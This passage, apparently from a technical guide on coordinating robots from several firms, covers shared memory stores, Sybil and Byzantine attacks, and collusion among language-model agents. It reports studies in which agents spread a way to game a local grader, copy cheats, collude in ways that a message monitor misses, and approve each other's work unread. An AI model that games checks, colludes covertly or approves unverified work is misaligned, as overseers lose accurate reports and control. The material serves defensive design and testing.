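With full visibility, agents copied the best program they could see. On average, more than half of the swarm was soon working on descendants of one program, and it reached that point about twice as fast as in a sparse network. That program had only a small lead when the swarm committed to it, so small early differences probably decided the outcome, as they did for the ants on the double bridge. The swarm's results then stopped improving on a held-out test of cases outside the local grader.

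Copying also spread a way to game the local grader, which scored agents while they worked. Once one agent found the trick, nearly all the others copied it. More than 90 per cent of the late gains in score didn't carry over to the held-out test. Gaming spread in all four fully visible runs, but sparse networks contained it in 12 of 13 runs.

Each condition had only three or four runs, because every run used 32 agents that each wrote about a million tokens. Even so, a difference as large as 4 of 4 against 1 of 13 would arise by chance only about 0.2 per cent of the time if the runs were independent and equally prone to gaming. The sparse runs combine several conditions, so they don't show which network is best.

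Bakker also reports that after the fully visible swarms stalled, sparse ones gained 5 to 16 times as much on the held-out test. That comparison is harder to interpret because a stalled swarm gains very little, so even a modest gain by a sparse swarm can be many times larger.

Early convergence and gaming are at least partly separate problems. Fully visible swarms still converged early when Bakker prevented the gaming, and a smaller set of runs with another model and another task showed the same pattern.

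These results are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, who compared sharing to no sharing, whereas Bakker compared sharing with everyone to sharing with a few. Together, the results suggest that agents searching for a good solution should share their work, but not all of it with everyone at once.

Agents don't copy every cheat they find. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) added a test hack, marked as approved, to a code repository and ran Claude Code on the repository 200 times. No run copied the hack, and none removed it. Mawer contrasts this with a Harvard preprint in which 94 per cent of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and concludes that the rules for accepting work matter more than the presence of a cheat in the code. That fits Bakker's experiment, where agents could see that the gamed programs scored well.

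### Setting up a shared store

If the three firms give their robots a store for notes about lanes, jobs and chargers, the firms first have to decide who can read which notes. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate storage wherever the designer doesn't intend agents to share. Not telling the robots about each other isn't enough, because they may find each other's entries anyway.

Each robot could have private notes, each firm could have its own board, and all seven robots could share a board for matters such as blocked lanes. The drawback is that robots will repeat some work. If A2 finds a quicker way round a pallet and writes it only on firm A's board, C1 will have to find it too.

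For a search problem, such as improving the program that writes the timetable, the firms could let each agent see only a few others' attempts. Good ideas then spread more slowly. In a group of 32 where visibility is mutual, a breakthrough needs at least four rounds of copying to reach everyone if each agent sees three others, and at least two if each sees six. A group in a hurry may prefer wider visibility, despite the risk of early convergence.

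If the firms do want robots to share, the instructions should tell them to write down useful results and check the board again before they finish. This takes extra model calls. Abrahamsson and colleagues' GPT-6 Astra agents typically listed the store's contents three times when told to check again, and once without that instruction.

Every entry should carry its author's name, as lane marks should, and the store should add the name so that robots can't write under one another's names. Robots reading the entries can then discount notes from a robot that is often wrong. But names also show each robot who else is present, and firm A's robots might use them to ignore useful notes from firm C. The firms could record the names in a log and hide them from the robots, but then the robots couldn't use them to discount unreliable notes.

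Separate namespaces prevent accidental overwriting. If every entry's name begins with its writer's name, A1 and A3 can both save an `eighth_term` without a clash. But a partner's result is harder to find, because an agent has to know whose section to look in. The common board therefore needs a few agreed names, such as "south lane", and a rule that a new report doesn't delete the previous one.

Entries also need expiry times, as "free" marks do, and the expiry time for a job claim is a compromise. Suppose a claim lapses after ten minutes. If a robot breaks down just after claiming a job, the job waits ten minutes for another robot. If a working robot needs twelve minutes, a second one may start the same job before the first has finished. Robots can avoid this by renewing their claims while they work, which takes more messages and fails when a radio link drops. The store should also refuse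 changes from a robot whose claim has lapsed, because that robot might overwrite its replacement's work.

A log of who wrote and read each entry lets the firms find channels they didn't plan. Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest monitoring for cases where an agent reads an entry written by another agent. The log can show that C1 used B2's note, but not whether B2 wrote it for C1. Firm A could also learn from the log which jobs firm C was considering, so the firms need to agree on who keeps it and who may search it.

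Finally, the firms should judge shared work by a test the agents can't see. If they have records of 60 evenings, they could let the agents develop the timetable program on 40 and keep the other 20 for the check, though this leaves the agents with less to learn from. Each result the firms pass back reveals something about the hidden evenings, so they should run the check rarely and replace those evenings from time to time. If a program's score keeps rising on the 40 evenings but not on the 20, the firms should stop the other agents from copying it until someone finds out why.

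## Testing a scheme against hostile, colluding and misaligned participants

Each scheme for the yard depends on an assumption about its participants, for example, that at most two of the seven robots are faulty. Before relying on a scheme, the firms should find out how easily its assumption could fail and what would happen if it did. They can start with the list of members.

### Who counts as a participant

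Suppose any robot can join the yard's votes by announcing a name, and C1 joins twice more under invented names. The group now appears to have nine members and should tolerate two liars, but C1 controls three of the votes, which makes this a Sybil attack. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to confirm identities, such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large network could realistically meet.

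Robots that know one another only through messages can tell whether two names belong to different robots only by setting a task that one robot couldn't do alone. In proof of work, the challenger sends each name a different random number. The robot behind the name has to combine it with other numbers until a hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length code, produces a code that ends in, say, 20 binary zeros. This can only be done by trial and error, which takes about a million attempts on average.

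Douceur shows that a machine with ρ times the computing power of the weakest member can hold ρ names, because it can solve ρ puzzles in the time the weakest member needs for one. If firm C connects C1 to a server a thousand times as powerful as a robot, C1 can pass for a thousand robots. The yard also has to challenge every name at the same moment, because otherwise C1 can solve one puzzle after another and collect names without limit.

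Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs two members to vouch for it, two dishonest robots can admit as many invented robots as they like. C1 can gain names even on its own if the others run their checks at different times. It can divide the other six robots into three pairs and show each pair a different name, solving one pair's puzzles before it approaches the next. It then has three names, each vouched for by two honest robots. A scheme that tolerates faults in a third of its names would then tolerate only a ninth of its robots being dishonest.

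An identity check avoids the contest over computing power, but it requires an authority that everyone trusts. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the checking is usually done manually or in person, which can be costly and slow in a large system. The authority also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen certificates.

Stakes are deposits that members lose if they cheat. They tie up honest members' money and require a reliable way to prove cheating. If each deposit buys one vote, a rich firm can buy many. If votes are proportional to deposits, a member gains no votes by splitting a deposit among several names, but the richest firm still has the most votes. Proof of work uses electricity even when nobody attacks, so it is a poor choice for robots that are low on battery.

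For three firms that know one another, a signed list of seven robots is the simplest option. They should avoid unknowingly relying on an authority. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identifies machines partly by internet address. The system depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and it would be weaker if addresses became easy to obtain.

### Several failures with one cause

The limit f applies to the number of failed robots, whatever the cause. Suppose five of the seven robots run the same language model, and glare on a charger makes that model report "works" when the connector is broken. That one flaw produces five wrong reports, which is more than the limit of two. Five robots are also a quorum, so they can record the wrong answer without the other two.

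Shared flaws can also make a reliability estimate far too optimistic. If each robot fails independently on 1 per cent of evenings, three or more fail together about once in 29,000 evenings. If the five robots share a flaw that appears on 1 per cent of evenings, the yard exceeds its limit about once in 100 evenings.

To keep a flaw in any one model within the limit, at most two robots can run the same model, so the yard needs at least four models. The same limit applies to sensors, maps and owners. Firm A owns three robots, so the yard can't tolerate a hostile firm A. Treating each firm as a single participant doesn't help, because three participants can't tolerate one liar without signatures and reliable timing. To tolerate a hostile firm A, the firms would need at least ten robots with no more than three from any one owner, which requires a fourth firm.

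Different models may still make the same mistakes, so the firms should measure the overlap by giving every model the same test images. If two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of images and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on the same image about 1 per cent of the time. If that happens 8 per cent of the time, the firms should treat them almost as one model.

### When cheating pays

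A protocol that tolerates two accidental faults may still fail when robots can gain by cheating, because all seven could be tempted at once. *BAR Primer* (Clement, Li and colleagues) gives a worked example based on a classic protocol by Dolev and Strong. A sender signs a report and sends it to everyone. Each robot that receives it adds a signature and relays it to all those that haven't yet signed. After f + 1 rounds, a robot accepts the report if it has received exactly one version, and otherwise records the sender as faulty.

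With seven robots and f = 2, a lazy sender can save power by messaging three robots instead of six, and a lazy relayer can do so by messaging two instead of five. One lazy robot does no harm, because the report still reaches at least one honest robot that relays it to all five remaining robots.

But every robot has the same reason to save power. Suppose B1 sends its report only to A1, C1 and C2, and A1 relays it to just two robots, which happen to be C1 and C2. Both are Byzantine and stay silent. A1 and B1 accept the report, while A2, A3 and B2 receive nothing and record B1 as faulty. The honest robots disagree even though the number of Byzantine robots is within the yard's limit.

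Aiyer and colleagues built the Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model for this situation. Besides Byzantine and rational agents, it includes altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even at a cost to themselves. Their backup service doesn't depend on any agent being altruistic, and it uses several methods to make honesty pay:

- A machine that doesn't receive an expected message stops sending to the silent machine until the message arrives.
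- When a machine can choose between two messages, the honest one never costs more to send. A notice that a request timed out is as long as the longest possible request.
- A machine that responds late has to send an extra message as a penalty.
- Once f + 1 machines have reported another as unresponsive, the rest shun it too, because at least one of the accusers must be honest.

These methods work only if a machine gains more from membership than from saving effort. They also require 3f + 2 machines instead of 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so a group needs eight robots to tolerate two Byzantine ones. A slow sender benefits if its own proposal is accepted, so it can't take part in the steps that decide what happens to it.

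Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational machines don't collude, and count any that do as Byzantine. Firm A's robots have one owner, so they could exceed that limit by themselves. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, address coalitions directly. They call a set of strategies σ k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k agents, every alternative plan τ for the coalition and every member i,

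uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ for C, σ for everyone else),

where uᵢ is member i's expected payoff. With k = 1 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The condition rules out plans that benefit just one member at the others' expense. That matters in the yard, because firm A could order A2 to make a sacrifice for A1.

Their main example is a secret that agents can read only by pooling their shares, such as the key to a set of sealed bids. Each agent would like to collect the other shares and withhold its own. To prevent this, a trusted mediator gives out new shares in each round, which contain the real secret with probability α and are otherwise decoys. The agents can't tell which they have until all the shares are pooled. If an agent withholds its share, the exchange ends permanently.

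Suppose the key is worth 1 to a robot if everyone gets it, 2 if only that robot does, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding a share is worth 2α on average, so a robot gains nothing by it as long as α is at most 1/2. With α = 0.4, honest robots learn the key in 2.5 rounds on average.

Abraham and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, the agents can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, n agents can do this despite up to k colluding rational agents and t agents that may do anything, provided n > 3k + 3t. Seven robots can therefore tolerate two such agents in total, and the yard would need 13 to tolerate firm A's three robots and one broken robot. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) proves that without timing guarantees, some mediators cannot be replaced unless n > 4k + 4t. For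 those mediators, the yard would need 17 robots, and seven could tolerate only one colluding or faulty agent.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because Abraham and colleagues assume that agents lose nothing by sending messages. Clement and colleagues report that if agents lose anything by sending them, only trivial fault-tolerant systems can meet the combined standard for k colluders and t arbitrary agents. A designer may have to settle for making coalitions unprofitable in the cases that seem most likely.

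### One broken promise

Honest agents can add to the damage a liar does by responding badly to it. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested this with a stag hunt, a game in which four language-model agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone chooses the hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. Before choosing, each agent broadcasts one word, which doesn't bind its choice.

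In 20 five-round trials without a liar, all four agents hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds. The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that always said "stag" and always hunted the hare. Group success inevitably fell to 0 per cent, because success requires all four agents to hunt the stag.

The honest agents still chose the stag half the time. The rate was 98 per cent in the first round, before they had seen the betrayal, and then 43, 43, 27 and 38 per cent in the next four rounds. Each time an agent chose the stag in those later rounds, it gave up the 3 points it could have had from a hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually stopped choosing the stag for good and, as a group, averaged 2.42 points per round. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually kept trying and averaged 0.45. These are old models, so the difference between them matters less than the method of scoring honest agents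 separately from the group.

Honest agents found it harder to dismiss a liar that lied less consistently. When the hostile agent broke its promise only half the time, honest agents chose the stag 61 per cent of the time, and the group succeeded in 12 per cent of rounds. The liar averaged 2.64 points and the honest agents 2.37, but the margins of error are too wide to show that the liar really did better.

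In the yard, four robots might have to move at once to clear a lane. If B2 promises to move and stays put, the others waste power each time they try. The code should record broken promises and, after one or two, switch to a plan that doesn't need B2.

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could see in runs without a liar. Each agent in a ring saw its two neighbours' words, while in a star one agent saw every agent's word and the others saw only that agent's. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag.

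| | All messages visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt described what agents could see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Prompt didn't mention it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

They conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents knew that messages were hidden, not because they lacked the information. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The one that described the limits asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether cooperating was safe, while the other left out the number of players. Results under the two prompts differed by 30 points even when nothing was hidden, so these other differences probably matter too.

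This isn't a good reason to hide such limits from the robots. An agent that takes every message at face value may cooperate well with honest partners but be easy for a liar to exploit, and the experiment didn't test hidden limits with a liar present.

### Collusion in words and in actions

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into miscoordination and conflict, where agents fail to cooperate, and collusion, where they cooperate when they shouldn't. The private channels and shared memories that help agents work together can therefore also help them collude.

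In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured collusion in both messages and actions. They gave teams of language-model agents shared tasks, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and opened a private channel between two members. A judge model scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. To score the actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own action. They measured the pair's advantage as the other agents' average regret minus the pair's own.

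The two measures often disagreed. Some pairs planned to collude but then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call collusion "on paper". Others gained an advantage even though their messages looked innocent. A monitor that read only messages would raise false alarms about the first group and miss the second.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least 1 point in 15. When they opened the channel without that instruction, the advantage rose in 11 models, but the judge's score rose by at least 1 point in only 2. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as mostly hidden collusion. The count of 11 is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 would rise about 32 per cent of the time. The channel also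 gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

The hospital tests are more worrying for anyone who monitors only the overall result. The researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without reducing the team's total reward. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the team's overall regret stayed normal. The firms should therefore compare what each of them gets, and watch especially closely any robot that controls a shared resource. In further tests, auditing the private channel and checking claims against shared records each reduced collusion significantly.

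Once agents have begun to collude, removing the reward may not stop them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) had pairs of agents check each other's programming work. An agent could accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log was always too long to send, so the rules required every agent to reject everything. Agents earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the true quality of the work, so accepting usually earned the points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted anyway.

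After each pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued from it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped and agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
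| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the other still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model, although its new partner never did. When the reward stayed in place, collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6 Luna runs and in most or all runs with the other two models.

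The most effective repair was to make the rule possible to follow, which Cahyono did by removing the limit on message length. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, almost the same rate as agents with no memory of collusion.

This collusion was mild because the agents could not approve good work without breaking the rule. But a firm relying on their approvals would have believed that someone had read the logs. The firms should check that robots can obey every rule within their message limits and deadlines, and should occasionally plant a known fault to see whether the inspecting robot reports it.

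### When every agent follows the rules

If all seven robots shared B2's habit of overcharging, they could vote unanimously for a timetable that made the parcels late. No robot would have broken the protocol, so no choice of f would help.

Testing one robot may not reveal the problem in advance. Flint and colleagues found that groups sometimes settled on a word their members had initially disfavoured, and they warn that tests can miss risks that appear only at particular group sizes. Their study supports testing the whole group. But they stress that they measured departures from the agents' own preferences, not from human values, so the study can't show how often groups will act against their principals' wishes.

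The firms need to check the outcome against what they want, using information the robots don't control rather than the robots' own reports. For the yard, they could use departure times from the gate, electricity meter readings and customers' reports of late parcels.

One objection to such a check is that a single component that has to approve every timetable is an integrator, with the usual risks of delay, error and capture by one firm. Abraham and colleagues show that agents can sometimes replace a trusted mediator with a protocol, which suggests an alternative. But a mediator in their sense only processes what the agents tell it, so if no robot reports that the parcels matter, the protocol can't take them into account.

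The firms can limit the check's power instead. Each firm could review its own results after each evening, so no timetable has to wait for approval and no firm judges for the others. A firm that found a serious problem could return the yard to the default timetable for the next evening, but couldn't write a new one. The firms could allow each other only a few resets a month, to stop anyone from using them as a bargaining threat.

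A review after the fact comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as a collision. In those cases, a gate that can only refuse an action is worth the delay. Reviews that cover only a sample can also miss problems. If a firm checks one evening in ten at random, it has a 12 per cent chance of missing 20 bad evenings in a row.

### A test procedure

The firms can test any of these schemes in simulation before they use it, and again whenever one of them changes a model.

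1. **State the threat model.** Write down how many robots may be hostile, what they want, and whether they can send different messages to different peers, delay messages, invent names or talk in private. Include the failures that one model or owner could cause.
2. **Run a control.** Run the same tests with no hostile robots. El Mir and colleagues' groups failed in 23 per cent of rounds without a liar, and a test with only hostile runs would have blamed the liar for those failures too.
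3. **Vary the hostile share.** For seven robots, test none, one, two and three. The scheme should withstand two, and the runs with three show whether it stops or makes wrong decisions when it fails.
4. **Score safety and liveness separately.** Count conflicting or invalid decisions in one column and missed deadlines in another. A scheme that stops under attack may suit a narrow lane, but not a charging queue where robots are about to run out of power.
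5. **Score what each participant gets.** Record the honest robots' losses, each firm's share and the results that matter to the principals, since a normal total can hide a successful coalition.
6. **Use plausible adversaries.** If honest estimates run from 20 to 24, include a liar that reports 24 as well as one that reports 100. Include one that behaves well for a week before it cheats, and one that breaks only half its promises. At least one attack should come from somebody who knows the scheme and has time to look for its weaknesses.
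7. **Report the uncertainty.** Give the number of runs and a confidence interval for each failure rate.

A clean record from a few runs proves little. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no failures in 25 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the firms would need 299 runs without a failure. Both limits apply only to the attacks they tested. A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so one attack that succeeds reliably matters more than a low average across many.

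The table lists a likely weak point of each scheme, which is a good place to begin testing.

| Scheme | Main assumption | Cheapest attack | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | At most two of seven robots are faulty | Exploit a flaw that three robots share, or invent names | Conflicting records, or several robots making the same error | A certified list, and at most two robots per model |
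| Paxos or Raft | Robots crash but never lie | Vote for two leaders in one term | Two leaders at once | Use PBFT between firms |
| Filtered averaging | At most f neighbours lie, and the network is robust | Keep reporting a value at the edge of the honest range | The result changes a lot with f | Add links and check reports against a meter |
| Discussion among language models | Agents want to agree and can tell when they have | Keep objecting until the deadline | Frequent timeouts | Fixed rounds, with votes counted by code |
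| Agents that inspect one another | Inspectors look for faults | Approve each other's work unread | Approvals without evidence | Rules that agents can follow, and planted faults |
| Two-party bargaining | Each side knows its own limit and keeps to it | Exaggerate the fallback | Claims that nobody can verify | Verified facts, and a limit enforced by code |
| Division by majority vote | No two firms form a lasting bloc | Vote to give the third firm nothing | The same pair keeps winning | Unanimity with a fair default |
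| Auction | Bids are honest | Overbid | Bids far above measured need | Caps or payments |
| Marks in the yard | Robots mark only trips they have made | Lay a false trail | More marks than trips | Write limits, and sensors that confirm trips |
| Shared store | Entries are accurate and stay intact | Plant or overwrite an entry | One entry quickly spreads to every agent | Verified authorship, separate namespaces and hidden tests |
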